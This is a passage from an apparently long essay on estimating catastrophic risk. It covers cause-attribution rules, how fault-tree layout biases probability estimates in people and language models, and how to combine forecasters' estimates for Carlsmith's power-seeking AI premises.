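| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Here the removal shares add up to twice the total, because removing either the AI system or the weapons would prevent the war. The analyst must also decide what would replace the removed cause. If human officers had a 0.4% chance of making the same mistake, replacing the AI system with them would lower the risk by only 0.6 percentage points.

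The tournament's rule for extinction caused by AI, which McCaslin and colleagues adopted, is broader than the nearest-cause rule. It covers direct causes and also events that would have been very unlikely "but for" AI's involvement in the preceding year. Small changes to a scenario can change which cause it is assigned to.

| What happens | Caused by AI? |
|---|---|
| In a calm year, an AI system reports a false attack, and the war leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive within months | Yes |
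| The same false report comes during a crisis that already had a 30% chance of leading to such a war | Unclear. The "but for" clause doesn't cover it, but AI might still count as a direct cause |
| The false report starts the war in a calm year, but hunger takes three years to reduce the population below 5,000 | It depends on whether "the event" is the war or the extinction |
| An AI error causes a border clash, and the resulting hostility leads to a nuclear war five years later | No, because AI's involvement came too early |

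The one-year limit stops forecasters from tracing every future disaster back to some early use of AI, but any such limit is arbitrary. The rule also allows the case to be counted under nuclear weapons, so the 1% could still be counted twice.

### Ord's appendix on combined risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures a risk's importance by how much it contributes to the total. He applies the removal rule to war between great powers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes his estimate that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if we knew no such war would happen. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks in his table. The proximate-cause rule would assign none of the risk to war whenever a weapon or a pathogen was the direct cause of death.

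A removal share also depends on how the risks are related. One check is to assume first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, and then that they exclude each other as far as possible. The results for a 10% risk and a 20% risk are as follows.

| Relation between the risks | Total | Fall without the 10% risk | Fall without the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happen together | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
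| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| The smaller happens only in futures where the larger does too | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |

The last row assumes that the smaller risk isn't a consequence of the larger one. If it were, preventing the larger would prevent both, and the total would fall by 20 points.

An appendix to the book describes some surprising effects of combining risks, which become important when the total is high. One is that prevention can have increasing returns. Suppose four equal, independent risks, each with a probability of about 16%, give a 50% total chance of catastrophe. Eliminating one lowers the total to 41%. Eliminating the others lowers it to 29%, then 16%, then zero. Each step reduces the total by more than the one before, because fewer risks remain that could still cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the first reduction of about 9.5 percentage points by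 four gives 38 points, which underestimates the full reduction of 50.

Large risks also matter disproportionately. When risks are independent, eliminating one reduces the total in proportion to its odds, p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. If humanity faces a 90% risk and a 10% risk, its chance of survival is 10% × 90%, or 9%. Eliminating the larger risk, which is nine times as likely, raises that chance to 90%, a gain of 81 percentage points, while eliminating the smaller raises it to 10%, a gain of one point.

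The difference is modest for risks of the size Ord discusses. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four readers, compares a 1 in 6 risk from AI with a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids. It uses the ratio of the probabilities to conclude that eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. The ratio of the odds is 20,000.

The same post questions Ord's advice that, if we don't know which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total. Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, but the post traces it to an article that states it only as a conjecture. The advice also depends on how "contribution" is defined. In the example of A and B, A would get ten times as much money as B under the first-to-occur rule, but the two would get equal amounts under the removal rule or the Shapley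 value.

### How people divide a budget among risks

People usually can't eliminate a risk completely, so the practical question is where the next dollar does the most good. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide spending among independent risks and compared it with what people do. In their model, humanity has a chance s<sub>i</sub> of surviving risk i, and spending v<sub>i</sub> on that risk raises the chance to s<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where a<sub>i</sub> is the increase per unit of spending. The aim is to maximize the product of these survival chances.

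The solution depends only on the ratio s<sub>i</sub> / a<sub>i</sub>. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next-lowest one, money should go to both risks so that their ratios stay equal. So if two risks respond equally well to money, the one that humanity is *less* likely to survive should get more. Raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% can be better than raising the other from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is 9% × 40% = 3.6% in the first case and 4% × 80% = 3.2% in the second.

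Suppose humanity has a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of surviving three risks, and spending the whole budget on any one risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 30 percentage points.

| How to spend the budget | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 4.8% |
| All on the risk with a 60% survival chance | 7.2% |
| Equal shares | 10.5% |
| All on the risk with a 20% survival chance | 12.0% |
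| Best division: 83%, 17% and nothing | 12.15% |

In the experiments, Americans recruited online played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three such risks. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120. After the researchers excluded everyone who failed an attention check, 2,072 people remained.

On average, people divided the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that responded well to money, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula with one weight for how well a risk responds to money and another for the survival chance. People's weight for the response to money was 2.39, compared with 2.98 for the best allocations, and their weight for the survival chance was 0.97, compared with 3.63.

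Different wording did not help. The researchers told one new group how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. They told another group this too, but also gave the factor by which spending the whole budget would multiply each chance of avoiding disaster, which contains the same information as the key ratio. Both groups divided the money much as earlier participants had. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

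Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. This seems sensible because it leaves the multiplication to a computer, but they haven't tested it. They also point out that their participants were not policymakers and that real projects usually have diminishing returns, which are a good reason to spread money more widely than their model recommends.

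A bigger reason for caution is that many of the problems involved enormous risks. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. If the survival chances are instead 90% and 99%, raising the lower one by a small amount is only 10% better than raising the higher one by the same amount. For risks this small, ignoring the survival chance makes little difference. Dividing money evenly is still a mistake in the model, because nearly all of it should go to whichever risk the money reduces most.

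Small risks can add up when people face them repeatedly. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10% per round, and could invest to lower it. Anyone who drew extinction lost their whole bonus and could earn nothing more. Even at 2.5%, someone who never invested would have only about an 8% chance of reaching the end. Participants invested poorly even though the risk in each round was small.

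## Experiments on how a tree's layout changes people's estimates

The participants who divided $100 million among three disasters spread it too evenly, and people tend to do something similar with probabilities. Experiments since the 1970s have found that redrawing a tree, for example by merging two of its branches, changes people's estimates, including those of experts, even though it shouldn't change the probability of any outcome.

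### The car that fails to start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports the classic experiment, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes it in more detail. The researchers gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start, with six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and divided the 100 among the branches. Other students did the same with a shorter tree, without branches for the starting system, the ignition system or mischief. The instructions for both trees warned that the named causes probably didn't cover everything, so students with the shorter tree should have put the missing causes under "all other problems".

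| Branch | Full tree | Shorter tree | Shorter tree, if students had allowed for the missing causes | Shorter tree, if they had ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | – | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | – | – |
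| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The last column scales up the full-tree answers for the four remaining branches until they sum to 100%. The real answers are within about one percentage point of it, so the students responded almost as if cars had no starter or ignition. (The 46.8% is what the full-tree group's answers imply, which isn't necessarily how often real cars fail for those reasons.)

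A third group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shorter tree | What it should have been | Share of the missing probability that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
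| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability as the students did on the same tree. But they still moved less than half of it, and only 29 mechanics took part. Ofir, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

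In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving out branches can therefore lower the estimated total as well as shift weight to the remaining causes. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within the branches made little difference.

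### Why people neglect missing branches

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people may not think of causes the tree doesn't mention. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If vandals drain the tank and the tree has no branch for mischief, people could sensibly put that cause under "fuel system". The third is credibility, meaning that people may trust whoever drew the tree to have named everything important.

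Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity made it worse. Credibility explained none of the neglect, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

Ambiguity isn't entirely the estimator's mistake, since someone who puts the drained tank under "fuel system" hasn't forgotten it. A rule that assigns each event to exactly one branch should remove the ambiguity, but it won't help with causes that nobody thinks of.

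### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Describing H by its parts usually brings more evidence to mind, so s(H) rises although the event is the same.

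Suppose "catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If naming several kinds of catastrophe raises its support to 1.5, the judged probability rises to 14%. If the forecaster instead describes several ways things could go well, raising the support for "no catastrophe" to 12, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 8%.

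In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the probability of various causes for a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average they gave natural causes 58%. But when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%.

| Causes of death | Judged as one event | Sum of three parts judged separately | Approximate true share |
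|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

The true shares come from the mortality figures in Slovic and colleagues. Splitting raised both estimates, whether or not they were too low to begin with, so the first became more accurate and the second much less accurate.

Naming the parts of an event usually raises people's estimate of its probability, but not always. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment in which people judged an event to be *less* likely when its description named an unlikely part plus a remainder. "A pandemic from a frozen mammoth or any other source" might therefore seem less likely than "a pandemic". In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities people gave the parts sometimes summed to more than the probability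 they gave the whole, and sometimes to less.

### The pull toward equal probabilities

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found another effect of layout. They suggest that people start by giving every branch the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple way to write this is

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / n,

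where n is the number of branches and w is the weight on equal shares. In five studies, people's estimates leaned toward equal probabilities for whatever branches they saw. The effect was weaker for people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. The forecasters in the dispute over London argued for equal shares deliberately, but Fox and Clemen's participants leaned toward them without meaning to.

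A question's wording alone can suggest the branches. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and pulls answers toward 50%. "Which day will be the hottest?" suggests seven and pulls the answer for Sunday toward 14%. In one such experiment, published by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich in 2003, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested several.

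Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. The weather and job questions showed the effect again, though more weakly. A question about business did not, and neither did an experiment in which people chose between two bets instead of stating a probability. In the original bet experiment, 23% had picked the riskier bet with one wording and 11% with the other. The effect on stated probabilities therefore looks real but smaller than the early studies suggested, and it may not carry over to decisions.

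A pull toward equal shares can't explain the car experiment by itself. It should have moved each of the shorter tree's four branches toward 25%. Instead, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, and "all other problems" ended up at 14% when it should have been 47%. The students must have forgotten or misfiled the missing causes. Fox and Clemen found that forgetting and ambiguity can't fully account for their own results. Both kinds of effect probably influence estimates in most trees.

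### What to expect in a catastrophe tree

If forecasters of catastrophe behave like these participants, they will give too much weight to a cause split into several branches and too little to a route without its own branch, because they will move only part of that route's probability to the catch-all branch. Suppose a forecaster believes that, if a catastrophe happens, the chance that it comes from AI is 50%, from nuclear war 25% and from a pandemic 25%, but their estimates give these beliefs 80% weight and equal shares for every branch 20%. With three branches, pandemics get 27%. If the tree divides pandemics into natural outbreaks, laboratory leaks, terrorism and state attacks, they get 33% in total, and AI falls from 47% to 43%.

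The effect on the total depends on which side of the tree has more branches. In the following examples, the forecaster believes catastrophe has a 10% chance and puts a 10% weight on equal shares.

| Layout | Branches that end in catastrophe | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, and four different futures without one | 1 of 5 | 11% |
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 1 of 2 | 14% |
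| Three named causes, other causes, no catastrophe | 4 of 5 | 17% |
| Eight named causes, other causes, no catastrophe | 9 of 10 | 18% |

The estimate is higher than the belief in every row because the belief is below the equal share. Along a single path of yes-or-no stages, the same habit moves each answer toward 50%, which is one source of the multiple-stage fallacy. People will therefore tend to give a higher estimate with a list of many causes than with a long chain of likely stages, even if the same person fills in both.

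The size of these effects is uncertain for experienced forecasters. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a 0.01% chance. On a yes-or-no question, the simple formula can produce that estimate only if the weight on equal shares is below 0.02%, so it doesn't describe how such people arrive at tiny probabilities. Layout may matter more when they divide a risk among its causes, because the shares are larger.

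### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Most layout experiments measure whether people's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. Splitting a question into stages can improve accuracy because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose someone's direct estimates of small probabilities are typically wrong by a factor of 10, and the same person instead estimates four stages and multiplies the results. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of equal size combine to about twice the size of one (the square root of four). The product will therefore also be wrong by about a factor of 10 if each stage is typically wrong by a factor of 3.2, since 3.2² is about 10. Splitting helps in this example only if the typical error at each stage is smaller than that factor of 3.2.

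This calculation understates the total error if the individual errors share a cause. If the layout pushes all four estimates in the same direction, none of the errors cancel, and the product is wrong by a factor of 3.2⁴, or about 100.

In *Judgmental decomposition: when does it work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether splitting a question into parts improves estimates, using 280 people and ten problems with known numerical answers. Estimating several component numbers and multiplying them made the answers more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made them less accurate for other quantities. This makes sense because someone who already has a good idea of the answer gains little from splitting the question and can make new mistakes in the parts. The probability of a global catastrophe is both extreme and uncertain,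 which favors using a tree. But the experiments were about quantities, so they are only indirect evidence about probabilities far below 1%.

In the language-model experiment by Bosse and colleagues, subquestions slightly improved forecasts. The researchers told the model that wrote the subquestions that the forecasters answering them would not know the main question. Those forecasters therefore couldn't adjust their answers to match a total they already had in mind, as a person who fills in a whole tree can.

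### Remedies

Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities should help a little, since Tversky and Koehler found that the total of the estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people estimated frequencies. But it isn't enough, because students in the car experiment estimated frequencies ("for every 100 times") and still ignored most of what was missing from the tree.

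Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that people anchored on the numbers in a survey even when the researchers had designed it carefully. They recommend estimating the bias with a statistical model and then correcting for it.

The formula for equal shares shows how such a correction could work. Suppose a forecaster gives the same branch 13.5% in a tree with three branches and 8.5% in a tree with six. The equal shares are 33.3% and 16.7%, so

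w = (13.5 − 8.5) / (33.3 − 16.7) = 0.3,

and the underlying belief is (13.5% − 0.3 × 33.3%) / 0.7, or 5%. Simply averaging the two answers would give 11%, more than twice as much, because both layouts pull the estimate upward. The correction assumes that w is the same in both trees and that the forecaster doesn't just repeat the first answer. It also ignores forgotten causes, which the car experiment suggests can be the bigger problem.

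Averaging can still be useful if different methods have different errors. In their experiment on correlations, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (*Assessing dependence*, 2000) also found that averaging one person's estimates from several methods could improve accuracy. They didn't test tree layouts, so their result is only a reason to expect that averaging estimates from several layouts would help. The best layouts to combine would be ones that bias estimates in opposite directions, such as a tree that divides the causes of catastrophe finely and another that finely divides the futures without a catastrophe.

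A forecaster can ask separately how much of the risk in the catch-all branch comes from causes that the tree doesn't name. It seems wise to list some of those causes first, because availability is a large part of the problem. But a two-way split between named and other causes could pull the catch-all toward 50% and make it too large. A similar effect may help explain why the superforecasters' separate total for extinction in the 2022 tournament left so much room for unlisted causes, the opposite of what the students did with the car.

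### Layout effects in language models

Several experiments from 2026 tested "decision models", which give a probability for each answer to a question instead of writing text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) took 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and asked about each label separately. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model, summed to 114% on average, much as support theory predicts for people. Those from Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, did not show this pattern. Neither model gave an event a higher probability when the question listed its parts, so Jev's judgments only partly resembled people's.

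Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, merged options in multiple-choice questions about images. On a question about where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 98%. After the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave the merged option 31%. Across 3,427 merged options, this model's probabilities were on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of those it gave the separate options. The gap was 5.4 points for the largest model in the same family, which had about thirty times as many parameters.

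Training the smaller model on correct answers made it more accurate but didn't remove its inconsistency. Noh and colleagues then trained it on the same questions with their options merged, split and reordered, using targets that all came from one set of probabilities. Its average inconsistency on merged and split questions fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points, with no loss of accuracy.

Wording alone can also reverse an answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev a standard test of the conjunction fallacy, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording and incorrectly in all 500 with an edited version. One possible reason is that Jev had learned the answer to the original problem, which is famous.

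These models were judging images and short texts, so the size of the effects may be different in forecasts of catastrophe. This would be easier to test with language models than with people, because a researcher can give a model the same tree in twenty layouts, each in a separate session without access to its earlier answers.

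## Averaging the trees of several forecasters

Forecasters who fill in the same tree give different probabilities. One way to combine them is to average the probabilities at each stage and multiply the averages. Another is to multiply each forecaster's probabilities and then average the products. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose Ann gives 90% to each of two stages and Ben gives 10% to each. Ann's total is 81% and Ben's is 1%, so their totals average 41%. But the average at each stage is 50%, and two stages at 50% multiply to 25%. If p and q are a person's answers for the two stages, then

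mean of (p × q) = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q.

The covariance is positive when forecasters who give one stage a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too. Averaging stage by stage leaves out the covariance, which in this example is 16 percentage points, the whole difference between 25% and 41%.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gave probabilities for its premises, and nine gave a number for all six. Carlsmith's own estimates bring the number of complete trees to ten. Levinstein, one of the reviewers, gave 75%, 65%, 65%, 80%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 11.4%. The published table lists only individual answers, so the combined totals below are new calculations from it.

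| How to combine the ten trees | Total |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the mean | 10.6% |
| Take the mean at each stage, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the median | 4.3% |
| Take the median at each stage, then multiply | 8.9% |

The first total is almost twice the second because pessimism at one stage tends to go with pessimism at others. The correlation is strongest, at 0.91, between the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance that a failure leads to disempowerment. One reviewer, Thorstad, gave these two stages extreme estimates of 0.1% and 0.5%, but the correlation is still 0.87 without those estimates. But people who thought the technology more feasible tended to see weaker incentives to build it (a correlation of −0.41).

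Using medians reverses the order of the two totals. Suppose three people each give 10% to one stage and 90% to the other two, and each picks a different stage for the 10%. The median at every stage is 90%, so the medians multiply to 73%, although each person's own total is 8.1%. Several reviewers similarly gave low probabilities to one or two stages. One anonymous reviewer gave 90% to feasibility and to disempowerment but only 10% to serious damage, and had an overall total of 2.3%.

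It is possible to publish a figure for each stage and still get the right total. If p<sub>i</sub> is person i's probability of getting through all the earlier stages and q<sub>i</sub> is the same person's probability for the next one, the group's figure for the next stage should be

Σ p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub> / Σ p<sub>i</sub>.

This average weights each person's estimate by how likely they thought events were to get that far. For Ann and Ben, it gives 82% at the second stage, and 50% × 82% = 41%.

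| Stage | Plain mean of the ten | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 62% | 62% |
| Incentives | 69% | 66% |
| Difficulty | 51% | 59% |
| Damage | 58% | 66% |
| Disempowerment | 52% | 71% |
| Catastrophe | 85% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 10.6% |

The weights follow from the chain rule. They quantify the earlier point that forecasters who were right about the early stages deserve more say about the later ones. The drawback is that a few forecasters dominate the later stages. By the last stage, two of the ten, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have about two-thirds of the weight.

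### Kokotajlo's missing 21 points

Kokotajlo gave the six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The column for overall risk is labelled "not necessarily calculated from previous premises", so the difference need not be a mistake.

Part of the gap may come from catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. If these explained the whole gap, the six premises would cover only 67% of the risk he had in mind. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the overall risk in the report's sense and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe that involves AI. He thought the premises missed some cases, such as people deploying systems that don't look attractive to use.

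Kokotajlo also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted his overall figure more than the product. Slightly higher probabilities at each stage would close the gap. His answers have the same product as six stages at 87% each, and six stages at 93% would give 65%. He also argued for giving some weight to people more pessimistic than himself, and may have done so only in the overall figure.

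Using his 65% instead of his 44% raises the mean of the ten totals from 10.6% to 12.7% and leaves the median at 4.3%.

### The superforecasters' numbers

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, made forecasts on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and everyone could update a final time in May 2023. According to *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's account of the project, the May figures are medians of each person's latest forecast.

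| Premise | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the overall forecasts | 0.3% | 1% |

The product of the stage medians was a fifth of the overall forecast in May and three times the overall forecast in September. The median overall forecast can differ from that product in either direction even if every forecaster is coherent, so neither gap shows that anyone made a mistake, although the May gap resembles the multiple-stage fallacy. In September, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a number at every stage. Multiplying each person's answers gives a median of 0.14% and a mean of 1.5%, and two people account for 80% of that mean.

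Good Judgment also asked forecasters whether multiplying the stages gave a much higher or lower answer than estimating the overall probability directly. The public spreadsheet omits their replies, but its figures allow a rough check. Eighteen people gave probabilities for six stages and a single overall figure. For 13 of them, the overall figure is about equal to the product of their stage probabilities. Four gave a higher overall figure, and one gave a lower one.

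This is weak evidence that the stages were unbiased, because people whose figures match so closely probably calculated the overall figure by multiplying their stages. One of the four higher figures comes from a row that averages two forecasts made under different definitions. Two others look like misunderstandings. One person's stages multiply to 0.4% and another's to 0.007%, but they put the overall risk at 15% and 5%, the same figures they gave for disempowerment. They may have answered the disempowerment question with an overall probability instead of a conditional one.

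Averaging by stage does help to locate a disagreement. Compared with Carlsmith's original numbers, the superforecasters in May thought people were more likely to build dangerous systems but also more likely to keep control of them. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. Their lower overall estimate comes from the last three, which multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%.

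Part of that difference is a disagreement about values. The last premise is that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' median for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their six medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. A group can sensibly average its opinions on whether AI will take over, but a reader with different values should use their own probability for the last premise.

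### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

There are several ways to average the forecasters' total probabilities. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle value. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

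The choice of averaging method matters most when probabilities are tiny. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports that eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear attack on London in March 2022 ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%. The highest is four million times the lowest. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is 0.01%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.00001%, a thousand times less.

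Even if the other seven people had said zero, the highest estimate would bring the arithmetic mean of all eight to about 0.0025%, which is already as much as the 0.0024% that the group published. The following made-up examples show how one person out of eight affects each kind of average.

| Eight estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of 0.01%, one of 10% | 1.3% | 0.01% | 0.024% |
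| Seven of 0.01%, one of 0.000000005% | 0.0088% | 0.01% | 0.0016% |

For small probabilities, one high estimate can raise the arithmetic mean a lot, while one low estimate barely changes it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both. For Carlsmith and his reviewers, the geometric mean is 1.5%, but it rises to 5.1% without Thorstad, whose answers multiply to 0.00002%. Few people can tell one chance in a million from one in a billion, so it seems unwise to let that distinction change a group's answer threefold. To limit the effect of outliers in its London tree of October 2022, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of seven estimates at each stage and took the geometric mean of the rest.

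In the dispute over London, replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds lowered the earlier estimate of the annual probability of a nuclear exchange from 0.38% to 0.13%.

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that, when new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, it gives the same result whether forecasters update before or after averaging. The arithmetic mean of probabilities does not. Suppose two people put a risk at 1% and 50%, and then learn something that doubles the odds for both. They move to 2.0% and 66.7%, with an arithmetic mean of 34%. If they had averaged first, to 25.5%, and then doubled the odds, they would have reached 41%.

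However, the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen. One person gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and another gives 1%, 98% and 1%. Taking the geometric means of the odds and converting back to probabilities gives 41%, 41% and 1%, which sum to only 84% before rounding. Arithmetic means of the probabilities always sum to 100% here, which matters whenever paths in a tree are added up. They also suit disagreements in which one person's view of the world is right and the other's is wrong, because the total is then close to either Ann's 81% or Ben's 1%, and very unlikely to be halfway between them.

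In some studies, participants' trees have different shapes. Kwong and colleagues held three workshops in 2024 on how a crisis between the United States and a nuclear-armed rival might escalate. The 36 participants estimated the chance of moving from each of six thresholds to the next, starting with 100 additional deaths and an alert of the rival's nuclear forces. They could also add branches that skipped thresholds. They disagreed about whether an alert would come before or after the 100 deaths, so a probability "given an alert" described different situations for different people. The only safe way to average such trees is to calculate each person's total first.

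### Adjusting numbers until they are coherent

A group's averages can break the rules of probability even if no member's answers do, as happened when the average lifts exceeded their ceiling. Individuals also give answers that break these rules. One remedy is to find the set of numbers that follows the rules and is closest to what people said.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 80% and says it has only two possible causes, which are mutually exclusive and have probabilities of 20% and 30%. The causes sum to 50%, which is 30 points below the probability of the event. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, moves each of the three numbers by 10 points, raising the causes to 30% and 40% and lowering the event to 70%.

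This correction can't make the forecasts worse overall, if we score them by the sum of their squared errors.

| What happens | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Second cause | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The score improves by 0.03 whatever happens, but an individual forecast can still get worse. For example, if neither cause occurs, 30% was a worse forecast for the first than 20%.

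Joel Predd and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for groups in 2008. It can use answers from people who skip some questions, so it would suit the three reviewers of Carlsmith's report who left gaps. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues combined such corrections with weighting, giving more weight to people whose answers to related questions were more coherent. Coherence is only a rough guide to knowledge, though, because someone who gives every stage 50% and multiplies correctly is perfectly coherent.

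Minimizing squared changes also works badly for very small probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for four causes of extinction summed to 0.47%, and their median total was 1%. If a forecaster insisted there were no other causes, this correction would add 0.11 percentage points to each cause. AI would rise from 0.38% to 0.49%, but natural pathogens would rise from 0.0018% to 0.11%, a 60-fold increase that no superforecaster's reasoning would support. Multiplying every cause by 1.47 and dividing the total by 1.47 would also remove the gap, but would raise natural pathogens only to 0.0026% and lower the total to 0.68%. Adding a catch-all branch would be better still, because other causes may account for the gap.

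A similar adjustment is possible along a path. In the superforecasters' May numbers for Carlsmith's premises, multiplying the odds of every stage by 1.5 and dividing the odds of the overall forecast by 1.5 makes the product of the stages match the overall forecast, at about 0.67%. The disempowerment stage, for example, rises from 5% to 7%. But this treats the whole gap as error, when some or all of it may come from taking medians. Adjusting each person's tree separately before averaging avoids this problem.

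### Bates's argument that the mean misleads

Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that people who average forecasters' probabilities for each stage and multiply the averages overlook how uncertain the stages are. The essay drew on a survey of 42 readers of forums about AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. They answered questions based on Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers gave a 18.7% probability of catastrophe, while their direct estimates averaged 23.2%.

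Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six stages, and multiplied the six answers. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting probabilities were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure.

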